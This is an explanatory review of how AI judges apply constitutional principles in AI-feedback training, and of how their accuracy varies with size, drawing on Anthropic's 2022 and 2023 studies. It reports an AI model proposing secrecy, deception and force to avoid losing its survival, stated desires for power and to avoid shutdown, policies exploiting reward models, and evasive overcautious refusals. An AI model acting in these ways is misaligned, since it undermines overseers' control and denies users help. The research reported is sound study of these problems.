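# How the accuracy of AI judges on principle-based comparisons changes with judge size

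## What it means for a judge to follow a principle, and how that is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, into an assistant. People read pairs of responses and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is then trained to write responses that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses the same procedure, except that another language model, the judge, replaces the people. The judge chooses between two responses using a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful one. Developers call their list of principles a constitution.

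RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read through to find out what the model learned from them. A constitution fits on a few pages, and editing it changes the goal of training. This works only if the judge chooses the response that the principle favours, rather than simply the one it would have chosen without the principle. Judges differ a good deal in how well they do this, and size is an obvious possible reason. Size also affects cost, since one training run can require hundreds of thousands of verdicts.

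### From a principle to a trained model

The process starts with a prompt, for example a user's question, to which the model in training writes two responses. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the method, placed the conversation, one principle and both responses in a multiple-choice template. The responses appear as options (A) and (B), and the template breaks off just where the letter of the answer should come. The judge need not write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so the developers read off the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" and rescale them to add up to one:

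p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

A judge that gives (A) a probability of 0.6 and (B) a probability of 0.2, with the remainder going to other continuations, yields p = 0.75. Bai and colleagues used this number directly as a "soft" label and got much better results than with labels of 1 or 0. When they let the judge reason in writing before answering, it usually committed to one option, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Training went best when they limited those values to the range from 40% to 60%. Evaluators still use a similar method. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five open-weight judges answer with a single token (the unit of text that a model reads and writes), A or B, and the probability of that token measures the strength of the verdict.

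The labels then train a reward model, which Anthropic's papers call a preference model. As Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, describe it, this is a language model that scores each response by itself and learns to give the better response of a pair the higher score. In the usual form of the objective, the loss on one pair is

L = −p log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log σ(r_B − r_A)

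where r_A and r_B are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. For p = 0.75 the loss is lowest when r_A exceeds r_B by about 1.1. In the last step the policy, meaning the assistant itself, trains by reinforcement learning to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

The policy is therefore trained on scores that generalise from the judge's verdicts, not on the verdicts themselves. This makes consistent errors worse than random ones. Random errors make the reward model's scores noisier. If the judge errs in the same direction on many pairs, for example by favouring the longer response, the reward model can learn that bias and the policy can learn to write longer responses.

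In both Anthropic studies, each label is based on a single principle. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and drew one at random for each of 182,831 comparisons. Kundu and colleagues wrote four principles for each behaviour they wanted to discourage and again drew one per question. Anthropic has since moved away from a list of standalone principles, but its assistant, Claude, still uses the newer constitution to rank possible responses for training.

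### A clause from the public

Anthropic's staff chose the principles of the early constitutions. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public instead. They recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to vote on short statements and add their own on Polis, an open-source platform. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

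The votes revealed two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. To keep the larger group from deciding the outcome alone, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement and multiplied the two shares. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.72, just below the eventual cut-off of 0.723. That cut-off gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. The researchers then merged near-duplicates and rewrote each statement as an instruction that a judge could use. For example, a statement that AI should be respectful became an instruction to choose the most respectful response.

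Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the 75 resulting principles. Under principle 37, the judge should choose the response that "most encourages the user to look to other sources", or that discourages sole reliance on the assistant. This principle has essentially one requirement, or clause, which is that the response should encourage the user to consult sources besides the assistant.

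Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. One response gives a number of days, then advice on containers, reheating instructions and a list of signs that the rice has gone off. It is four paragraphs long and mentions no other source. The other response is two sentences long. It gives the same number of days and tells the user to check the national food agency's storage advice, since the assistant may be wrong. The clause requires the short response. Most people with no principle to apply would probably choose the long one, and so would a judge with a length bias, a tendency to choose the longer response regardless of quality. A judge's generic preference is what it prefers when it is given no principle. A conflict pair is a pair on which the principle and the generic preference favor different responses.

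If the long response had sent the user to the food agency and the short one had not, the clause and the generic preference would have led to the same verdict. A judge could then have chosen correctly without reading the principle.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the constitution. The model with the public constitution showed lower bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and matched the other in language and mathematics, but the researchers said they had no direct measure of how well the models followed their principles, including clauses like this one. In early 2025, *C3AI* still listed how closely such a model follows a specific principle as a question nobody had investigated. The judge, the reward model and the reinforcement learning all come between the clause and the finished model's behaviour, and the judge is the easiest of the three to test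 separately.

### Two quantities that go by the name of accuracy

Papers that report a judge's "accuracy" may mean its agreement with general human preference. People have compared the two responses without any principle, or with one as broad as "helpful", and the judge scores a point when it picks the same response they did. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) formalizes this by defining a judge as biased wherever its probability of preferring the first response differs from a human evaluator's. By this standard, a judge that faithfully applied clause 37 to the two answers about rice would be wrong, because most people preferred the other answer.

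Other papers take following a principle to mean agreeing with what a stated clause requires, so they need a different answer key. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, made one from human annotators' answers to narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response contains repetitions. They kept only the answers on which all three annotators agreed, and only pairs in which one response fulfilled the principle and the other did not. They built the test because two widely used benchmarks for reward models and judges mostly measure whether a response is correct, so a high score on them reveals little about whether a judge can compare responses on, for example, clarity when told to.

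An answer key of this sort makes sense only if the clause has an answer. Under number 71 of the public principles, a judge must pick the response that is "most worthwhile", and it is hard to see what it could apply there except its generic preference. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) reports how often several commercial models agreed on which response a given principle favours, counting only the cases in which both models of a pair thought that the principle applied. Two different models agreed 73.0% of the time, and a model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Language models had written the principles to summarise datasets of human choices, and some were vague or very narrow, so the figures may not apply to a carefully drafted constitution. They do suggest that judges cannot score perfectly on many principles, and that two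 judges of different sizes may disagree about a clause without either being clearly wrong.

Several criteria may not determine a winner, even if each one is clear. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs in which each response was better by some criteria and worse by others, with no rule for trading them off. GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest judge they tested, still named a winner in 176 of 400 presentations of these pairs, and in 119 of those it did not state the extra assumption needed to choose one. These conflicts are among written criteria, unlike a conflict pair such as the rice example, which sets a written principle against an unwritten preference. Experiments that show the judge one principle at a time avoid conflicts among criteria, which is one reason they are easier to interpret.

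### How much the conflict pairs count

Let q be the share of conflict pairs in a test, A_agree the judge's accuracy on the pairs where clause and generic preference agree, and A_conflict its accuracy on the conflict pairs, with the clause supplying the correct verdict in both cases. The overall accuracy is then

A = (1 − q) × A_agree + q × A_conflict

If q = 15%, a judge that ignores the clause and follows the generic preference 90% of the time scores 90% on the agreeing pairs and 10% on the conflict pairs, for a total of 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78. A judge that applies the clause with 78% accuracy on every kind of pair also totals 78%. The two judges are indistinguishable by total accuracy, even though a constitution would steer a policy with the second judge and have almost no effect with the first.

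| Judge | Agreeing pairs | Conflict pairs | Total at q = 15% | Total at q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the clause, follows the generic preference 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 78% | 50% |
| Ignores the clause, follows the generic preference every time | 100% | 0% | 85% | 50% |
| Applies the clause with 78% accuracy throughout | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Guesses, or looks only at position | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

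The second row matters for any curve of accuracy against size. If larger judges reproduce the generic preference more reliably but make no more use of the clause than small ones do, their overall accuracy at q = 15% still climbs from 78% to 85% in the table, which looks like progress in following principles. In general, a judge that ignores the clause gains 1 − 2q points of overall accuracy for every point it gains on the generic preference. That gain disappears only when half the pairs are conflict pairs.

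In the last row, a judge too weak to have any stable preference gets half of the conflict pairs right by chance, while a competent judge that ignores the clause gets only 10% right. Accuracy on these pairs could therefore fall with judge size before it rises. Only a score well above 50% would be evidence of clause tracking, meaning that the judge gives the verdict the clause requires even against its generic preference.

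Conflict pairs are also few. A test of 400 pairs with q = 15% has 60 of them, so a score near 50% on those pairs has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for the overall accuracy. Sixty pairs are enough to distinguish a judge that scores 10% from one that scores 78%, but too few to establish a five-point difference between judges of adjacent sizes.

One way around the shortage is to reverse the clause and keep the responses the same. If the judge sees the rice pair once with clause 37 and once with an instruction to choose the response that relies least on other sources, one of the two versions must be a conflict pair, whatever the generic preference is. Half of all verdicts then count as conflict verdicts, and a judge that ignores the clause cannot score above 50%. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a version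 of this test on medical conversations, with Qwen2.5-7B (an open model of 7 billion parameters) as the judge. The judge decided whether a single answer met a criterion, then decided again with the criterion reversed. A judge that follows the criterion should reverse its verdict, but Qwen2.5-7B did so in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. A language model other than the judge wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand. Faulty reversals may explain some of the failures, but are unlikely to explain most of them.

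Results from other judges are more encouraging. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) had judges decide whether content was safe under a strict written policy and then under a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe, which is the correct direction for a looser policy. The judges included GPT-5.4-mini and models from DeepSeek and Google, all much newer than Qwen2.5-7B. This test was easier because a more lenient policy shifts every item in the same direction, whereas reversing a medical criterion means something different each time.

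### The swap test

Position bias is the tendency to choose a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Evaluators detect it by running each comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and checking whether the judge picks the same response both times. According to *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), the procedure goes back to Zheng and colleagues (2023), who recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed, and is now common in AI feedback, including Google's work with PaLM 2 labellers. Wang and colleagues use a stricter rule from the benchmark JudgeBench, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right response in both orders.

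The score expected from chance depends on the scoring rule. Suppose each pair is shown in both orders. A judge that always picks option (A) is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on single orderings and 0% when both must be right. A judge that guesses at random also scores 50% on single orderings, but it gets both right 25% of the time. A judge with 80% accuracy on single orderings can score anywhere from 60% to 80% under the stricter rule. It scores 60% if every error is on a pair it gets right in the other order, and 80% if its choice never changes with the order. Scores from papers that use different rules are therefore not comparable until they are converted, which requires knowing how often the judge's choice changes with the order.

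Such reversals are frequent even among recent judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, eight judges reversed themselves on an average of 31.4% of comparisons, and the best judge did so on 24.4%. The rate depends heavily on the material. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), most of the 16 judges reversed themselves more often on JudgeBench than on the easier MT-Bench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often on MT-Bench. The direction of the bias also varies. When judges compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the swap changed Claude Haiku 4.5's choice in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of them it chose whichever response came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons and a much weaker lean.

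Position bias may do less harm in training than length bias. When the two responses come from the same model in random order, a preference for the second position favours no particular kind of response, so it mostly wastes labels. A length bias does favour one kind, and the swap test cannot detect it. The judge that always picks the four paragraphs about rice picks them in either order, so it passes the test perfectly, and its bias shows up only on conflict pairs.

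### What the size of a judge can mean

The most direct measure of a judge's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Both Anthropic papers use this measure. Bai and colleagues report models of up to 52 billion parameters, and Kundu and colleagues report models of up to 175 billion. "Mixture of experts" models have both a total and an active count, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Two judges in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* are of this type. The name Qwen3-30B-A3B gives both the total (30 billion) and the active number (3 billion), while the name Llama 4 Scout 17B gives only the active number, though the model has over 100 billion parameters in total.

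Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token. By this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes three times the compute of one with 20 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the smaller model is quite possibly the better judge.

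For most commercial models the developer publishes neither number, so researchers use the product tier instead. *LCES* (2025), a study of essay scoring, describes GPT-4o as one of the "larger models" and attributes its lower rate of order reversals to its size, though OpenAI has not published its parameter count. Tiers rank one developer's models at a given time fairly well by size, but they are of little use for comparing models across developers or years.

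Whichever measure a study uses, its larger judges tend to differ from its smaller ones in more than size, especially in generation (how recent the model is) and post-training (all training after the model has learned to predict text). *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) has an example in which generation outweighs size. On 1,120 pairs of answers, Llama3-8B, released in 2024, gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap in 76.2% of cases, while Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model with half the parameters, did so in 44.4%. Comparing the two by size alone would suggest that judges become less consistent as they grow.

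Pan and colleagues found a similar spread among models of almost equal size. They told judges to withhold a verdict whenever each response was better on some criterion, and counted how often a judge named a winner anyway. OLMo-Hybrid-7B did so on 17.6% of these pairs, Qwen3-8B on 25.7% and GLM-4-9B on 81.1%. Two larger models, of 24 and 32 billion parameters, did so on 8.9% and 10.4%, so size may also have an effect, but one much smaller than the gap between OLMo-Hybrid-7B and GLM-4-9B. The researchers also ran Qwen3-8B and two larger models with reasoning mode on, which makes a model write out its reasoning before the verdict but doesn't change its size. Together the three broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments.

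A comparison between models of equal size and shared origin can still be unfair. Claude Instant 1.2 had the same size, architecture and pretraining data as Huang and colleagues' two constitutional models, but they used it only for reference because the released product had additional features that might have distorted the result.

The cleanest way to test the effect of judge size is to compare models from one family that share their training data and post-training. Anthropic's 2022 experiments come close to this, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, are a more recent pair. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges picked a score from a five-point scale whose options appeared in ten balanced orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position too often, while GPT-OSS-120B chose each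 position about 20% of the time. Google's Gemma-3-27B favoured the last position. These results concern the order of score options, and bias from the order of two responses may not shrink in the same way.

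## Anthropic's 2022 curves on helpful, honest and harmless answers

Before training anything on AI feedback, Bai and colleagues tested whether a language model could pick the better of two replies. They gave 438 comparisons to a series of Anthropic's models, all pretrained in the same way and ranging up to 52 billion parameters, and plotted accuracy against parameter count, which is what judge size means in this section. The models date from 2022, so the sizes at which they did well are a poor guide to current judges.

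### The 438 comparisons

Each comparison is a conversation between a person and an assistant that ends in two possible replies. Anthropic researchers wrote 221 of them for an earlier paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), 61 concern honesty, 59 helpfulness and 58 harm, with 43 others. By late 2022 models could choose the better reply in well over 90% of these, which left little room for accuracy to rise. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote 217 harder comparisons, mostly about subtler kinds of harm. In some, the correct choice is a harmless and helpful reply over an evasive one.

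In a pair of this kind, a user might ask how to talk to a brother who has started taking drugs. One reply declines to discuss drugs, while the other suggests a way to open the conversation and names places where the brother could get help. A judge that treats refusal as the safe option gets this pair wrong, so the pair works much like a conflict pair. Bai and colleagues do not say how many of the 217 pairs are of this kind.

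The researchers ranked the replies in each pair themselves, by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and used their ranking as the answer key. A judge's score against this key partly measures its knowledge. The 2021 paper acknowledges that it does not try to separate alignment from capability, and that the honesty comparisons in particular depend on the model's expertise. A judge that does not know when a treaty was signed cannot tell that one reply gives the wrong year. Larger models know more facts, so their honesty scores would rise with size even if they were no better at weighing one reply against another.

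Pooling the two sets also hides how judges do on the harder one. If a judge gets 92% of the older comparisons right and 80% of all 438, its accuracy on the 217 harder ones is only about 68%. If it gets 75% right overall, its accuracy on the harder ones drops to about 58%, not far above guessing.

### Accuracy up to 52 billion parameters

Bai and colleagues tested two kinds of model on these pairs. The first was a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, which got a pair right if it gave the better reply the higher score. The second was a judge that answered in the same multiple-choice format as in training. The results are curves on a plot, so their order and shape are more reliable than any value read off them.

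The judges' accuracy rose with size. Writing out their reasoning before the verdict raised it further, with a significant benefit for the larger models. Having the judge write five separate arguments for each pair, then averaging the probabilities it gave to (A) and (B) after each one, brought a small additional gain. The largest judges approached the accuracy of the human-trained reward models, and Bai and colleagues wrote that the trends suggested models above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with them.

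That last claim is an extrapolation, since the plot stops at 52 billion parameters. It assumes that the judges' accuracy keeps rising with size and that the reward models, which can also be made larger, improve more slowly.

With 438 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. Comparing two versions of a judge is somewhat easier because they answer the same questions, but if they disagree on 15% of them, the difference between their accuracies still has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The gain from reasoning and the overall rise with size are probably not due to chance. The gain from averaging five arguments could be if it is only a point or two.

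The curves with and without reasoning may also come from different kinds of model. When Bai and colleagues produced labels for training, they used a purely pretrained model for verdicts without reasoning. For verdicts with reasoning, they used a model already trained with RLHF for helpfulness, because it wrote better arguments. If they did the same for the plot, part of the gain comes from post-training.

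Written reasoning did not always help larger models more. In another part of the method, a model criticises its own harmful reply and then rewrites it. Bai and colleagues compared this with asking for the rewrite directly. Criticising first made small models' rewrites more harmless but made no noticeable difference for large models. The 52-billion-parameter model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still generally more harmless than the original replies. A model can evidently improve a reply without correctly identifying what was wrong with it, and a judge may likewise reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning.

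The human-trained reward models are a weaker benchmark than they look. The people who supplied the harm labels were told only to choose the more harmless reply, and Bai and colleagues suspect that they often chose evasive ones and that the resulting reward models favoured evasion. If the reward models in the plot were trained on those labels, as seems likely, this bias lowers their scores on the harder comparisons, and a judge could match them without being as good as a careful human rater. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), also from Anthropic, had already found a different weakness on the 221 older comparisons. Its 52-billion-parameter reward model was confidently wrong on a few pairs, all of them about honesty. In each, the better reply was honest but unhelpful, and the worse one looked helpful and well written but contained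 a subtle error.

The judges' labels were nonetheless good enough to train on. Crowdworkers found the policies trained with these labels significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels. By then, however, Bai and colleagues had changed the instructions, telling crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. This helped the new policies, which were almost never evasive, and hurt the old ones.

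### Recognising and sorting harm

Bai and colleagues ran two more tests that did not involve comparing replies. They used conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming work, in which crowdworkers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour and then rate how harmful it was. They built a balanced set of 254 conversations that the crowdworker and an independent reviewer had both rated at the very top or very bottom of the scale. The judge had to decide whether the assistant in each conversation had behaved harmfully or ethically.

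The person in these conversations usually behaved badly, whatever the assistant did. A model that reacted to any ugly content would call nearly every conversation harmful and score about 50%, because half of them were not harmful. The researchers thought this might have made the test harder for small models. On the other hand, choosing only conversations with extreme ratings removed the borderline cases, where a judge would need a precise rule. Both written reasoning and worked examples in the prompt significantly improved accuracy.

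In the other test, the model read 287 harmful conversations and had to choose the right label for each from the nine that crowdworkers had given them most often. Guessing would score about 11%. Bai and colleagues concluded from both tests that using AI to identify harm should become more practical as models improve. Classifying harms is closer to applying a specific clause than choosing the less harmful reply is, because the model has to separate, say, theft from hate speech. But in this test the model never has to follow a written instruction to give a verdict that goes against its own idea of harm.

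### Calibration, soft labels and clamping

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 70% of the verdicts it gives with a probability of 70% are correct. Bai and colleagues found their 52-billion-parameter judge reasonably well calibrated on the helpful, honest and harmless comparisons. They suspected that this was why soft labels worked so much better than hard labels of 0 and 1.

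If a calibrated judge gives (A) a probability of 55% on each of 1,000 pairs, (A) is the better reply in about 550 of them. Hard labels would mark (A) as better every time, so about 450 would be wrong, and each would count as much as a label where the judge's probability was close to 100%. With soft labels, the reward model learns to score the two replies almost equally, which is about right when the judge's probability is so close to 50%.

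Written reasoning destroys this information because it pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1, whether the argument was good or bad. To recover a graded probability, the researchers would have had to sample several arguments for every label, using several times as much compute. Instead they clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly, and the 40–60% range they settled on helped more. Without clamping, policies learned to write more extreme replies.

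The clamp's strength follows from the loss function given earlier. For a label p, the loss is lowest when the reward model's scores for the two replies differ by log(p / (1 − p)). The table gives this difference for four levels of confidence.

| Judge's probability for (A) | Soft label, no clamp | Clamped to 20–80% | Clamped to 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
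| 95% | 2.94 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

With a hard label, the difference between the two replies' scores has no upper limit, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. With the 40–60% clamp, every verdict above 60% is treated the same, so the label carries little information beyond which reply won. A larger judge can then improve training mainly by picking the right reply more often. Better calibration can help only on pairs where the judge is close to undecided.

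Even with these precautions, policies that trained for too long became overly harsh, or ended most replies to provocative questions with stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers treated this as a policy exploiting its reward model. None of the principles requires such phrases, but several include friendliness or thoughtfulness as criteria, and a judge may well have favoured replies that contained them.

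### Sixteen versions of nearly the same principle

The curves could show when judges begin to apply particular clauses only if the clauses sometimes led to different verdicts. The 16 principles that Bai and colleagues wrote for comparing replies would hardly ever lead to different verdicts. Most are instructions to choose the less harmful or more ethical reply, worded slightly differently. In one, the standard is what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say, and in another the models are Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi. Two are only about manner, such as which reply is more "thoughtful, respectful and cordial". A judge with a good general sense of harm and politeness would choose the same reply under nearly all of them.

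A few of the principles are more specific. Three tell the judge to avoid replies that are preachy, accusatory or condescending, and one asks for the more "age-appropriate" and "family-friendly" reply. Suppose an adult asks a frank question about contraception and gets one clear, informative reply and one vague, demure one. The family-friendly principle favours the vague reply. A principle that asks only for the less harmful reply arguably favours the clear one, since bad information about contraception does harm. If Bai and colleagues had given this pair to judges of every size under both principles, a verdict that began to change with the principle at some size would have been evidence of clause tracking at that size. Their paper reports no such test, and no run in which the judge saw the pairs without a principle.

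There are conflicting hints about whether the judge responded to what the principles said. When the policies turned out too harsh, the researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage preachy and accusatory replies, and the policies seemed to improve. This suggests that a judge of 52 billion parameters did respond to a clause about tone, but the researchers had only an impression of the finished policies and no figures for the judge itself. In the stage where a model criticises and revises its own replies, they varied the number of principles and found no significant effect on how harmless the revisions were. This would be expected if the principles were largely interchangeable, although that stage uses a separate list from the judge's.

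Drawing a principle at random for each label made the reward model more robust than using the same principle throughout. This could happen even if the judge hardly distinguishes between the principles, because averaging over several wordings removes the quirks of any one of them.

Larger judges are therefore probably more accurate mainly because they recognize harm better in general, and partly because they know more facts. As in the earlier table of hypothetical judges, accuracy can rise with size even when the judge ignores the principle.

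### Later scores on the same comparisons

Kundu and colleagues used all 438 comparisons again in 2023, under the name Combined HHH. This time they tested reward models, with up to 175 billion parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about the extrapolation. One judge of 175 billion parameters produced all the AI labels used to train them. When its principles targeted specific traits, such as a stated desire for power, the reward model of 175 billion parameters did notably worse on the 438 comparisons than a model of the same size trained on human labels. Reward models did better than this trait model when the principles were about what was best for humanity. The most general of them also outperformed the human-trained model on a separate set of 500 harm comparisons, each with a label that four crowdworkers had agreed on.

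This gives the 2022 forecast some support, since a judge well above 52 billion parameters produced labels that could compete with human ones on harm. But the judge was the same in both cases and only the prompts and principles changed, so being large did not guarantee that a judge's labels would match human ones on the 438 comparisons.

Most other published scores cover only the 221 older comparisons, which became part of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), the researchers posed them as multiple-choice questions to Dromedary, an assistant they had trained largely on its own output under a short list of principles. Dromedary did much better than the open models LLaMA and Alpaca, particularly on harmlessness, and slightly worse than ChatGPT. Post-training is the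 obvious explanation, and the comparison is not evidence about the effect of size.

*FinGPT* (2023) translated the 221 comparisons into Finnish by machine, corrected them by hand and used them to test language models of several sizes that had no training as assistants. The models performed poorly, especially on helpfulness, and beat chance only in the "other" category. Performance showed some signs of a correlation with size, but every difference was within one standard deviation. The 2021 paper found that larger models without any alignment prompting did somewhat better overall. The two results need not conflict, because a modest trend would be easy to miss with only about 60 questions in a category.

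Nobody appears to have published the accuracy of 2025 or 2026 judges on all 438 comparisons. They would probably score very high, since 2022 models already came close to a perfect score on the older half. If so, the set could no longer distinguish a judge that follows principles from one with good general taste.

### Replications with models of about 8 billion parameters

Two studies from 2025 tried parts of the method on small open models, which by then could hold a conversation and follow instructions well enough. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, went through both stages with Llama 3-8B. The model criticised and revised its own replies to harmful questions, and Zhang trained it on about 10,000 of the results. The trained model then wrote two replies to each question, and a judge chose between them under one of Anthropic's principles. Zhang trained the model directly on the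 preferred and rejected replies, using direct preference optimisation instead of a reward model and reinforcement learning.

On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate, the share that got a harmful reply, fell from 71% to 42%. The model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell by 9.8%, almost entirely because its second-turn score dropped from 5.3 to 4.3. The model also began to repeat itself at the end of replies, thanking the user and wishing them a good day over and over. Zhang traced this to the model's own revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis.

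Zhang concluded that self-improvement is an emergent property, meaning one that appears only in sufficiently large models. The experiment cannot establish this, because no larger model went through the same procedure, and removing the emojis from the data might have been enough to prevent the problem. The pairwise judge was GPT-4o, a much stronger system than the 8-billion-parameter model, and it left about 3% of the pairs undecided because the replies were too similar. The study therefore supports using a strong judge to train a small policy, but it contains no evidence about how a small judge would have done.

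Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested only the criticism and revision steps, on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first removed the models' tendency to refuse by suppressing a single direction in their internal activations, so that any improvement would come from the criticism. They then gave the models 90 harmful requests, 15 from each of six categories. Llama 3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on the same base, produced much less harmful revisions. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B improved little. These two models often failed to notice that a reply was harmful, and some of their criticisms suggested ways to make the harmful reply better. The four models are so similar in size that something else must explain the difference, probably in part the removal of refusals, which damaged Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2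 more than the others.

The same models did well on multiple-choice questions. After the change, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 67% to 88% on the seven categories of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. On a test that asked whether a described action was wrong, its accuracy fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, because it answered "no" almost every time. The reasoning model wrote the safest revisions, even though it scored lowest of the four in six of the seven SafetyBench categories.

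For these models, then, multiple-choice accuracy was a poor predictor of whether they could find the harm in a reply without being given options. Anthropic's 438 comparisons were also multiple-choice questions. The format is suitable because a judge also chooses between (A) and (B) during training, but a high score does not show that the judge could name what was wrong with the reply it rejected. Neither replication measured the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter judge on pairs of replies.

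## Anthropic's 2023 test of specific and general principles

Anthropic's 2022 principles were too similar to one another to show whether a judge responded to the particular clause in its prompt. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues wrote much narrower principles, each about one kind of statement an assistant might make about itself, and compared them with a short list about the good of humanity. They mainly varied the size (parameter count) of the reward model, while the judge had 175 billion parameters in every experiment.

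### Five traits and twenty principles

Anthropic's assistants sometimes made disturbing statements about themselves. The researchers asked one model, trained with RLHF only to be helpful, what it would do if others wanted to take away something essential to its survival. It proposed secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. Kundu and colleagues chose five traits of this kind: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risks, and insistence on having an identity of its own. They call the desires "stated" because they don't claim that a model really wants anything.

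A pretrained model wrote nearly 20,000 questions for each trait, 98,777 in all. One question was whether it is wrong to turn off an AI without its approval. A second model wrote two replies to each question. The judge, a pretrained model not further trained as an assistant, received some worked examples, the question, one of the four principles for that trait and both replies. Its probabilities for (A) and (B) became a soft label, as in 2022. The judge may have learned part of what to look for from the worked examples rather than from the principle.

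For some traits, the four principles are close to rewordings of each other. All four self-replication principles favor the reply that shows the least interest in it. The principles about power vary more. One favors "less of a desire for power and control", another favors humility, and a third favors an assistant that is happy to follow directions.

The principles about identity are harder to apply. One asks for the reply "most consistent with Parfit's views on identity", which is useful only to a judge that knows the philosopher Derek Parfit thought personal identity mattered less than people assume. Two others seem to conflict, since one favours greater belief in the continuity of identity and the other favours replies that avoid implying that an AI has a persistent identity over time. A judge that applied both faithfully would label some similar pairs in opposite ways.

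Questions like these can produce conflict pairs. Asked about turning off an AI without its approval, one reply might discuss AI rights thoughtfully and at length and conclude that approval is required, while the other says in a single sentence that people should be free to turn it off. A judge following the principles on self-preservation must choose the short reply, but a generic preference would probably favour the long one. Kundu and colleagues do not report how many of their pairs were like this, or how often the judge's verdict matched its principle.

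### The judge stayed the same size

Four models took part in each experiment, and they did not all vary in size.

| Model | What it does | Sizes tried (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Response generator | Writes two replies to each question | 6.4, 22, 175 |
| Judge | Picks the reply that fits the principle | 175 |
| Reward model | Learns from the judge's labels to score single replies | 6.4, 13, 22, 52, 175 |
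| Policy | Trains on the reward model's scores | 175 |

A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the judge that labelled its training data. If a judge picks the right reply 75% of the time and its errors are random, the correct pattern is still clear across nearly 100,000 labels, and a large reward model may learn it well enough to be right almost every time. A reward model too small to recognise the trait would do badly even with perfect labels.

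The results below therefore concern how large a model must be to learn a clause from labels. To measure the effect of judge size, Kundu and colleagues would have had to give the same pairs to judges of several sizes, then compare the verdicts with human answers or train reward models of one size on each judge's labels.

### The jump between 52 and 175 billion parameters

The researchers tested the reward models on nine sets of questions, one for each of these traits:

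- desire for power
- discomfort with a lack of power
- desire for self-replication
- desire not to be shut down
- desire for survival
- risk-seeking
- desire to preserve its options
- desire to increase its options
- desire for self-identity

Language models wrote the questions in eight of the sets, which came from a collection Anthropic published in 2022. Kundu and colleagues made the ninth, on self-identity, by the same method. They note that the sets overlap, since a wish to survive and a wish not to be shut down are much the same.

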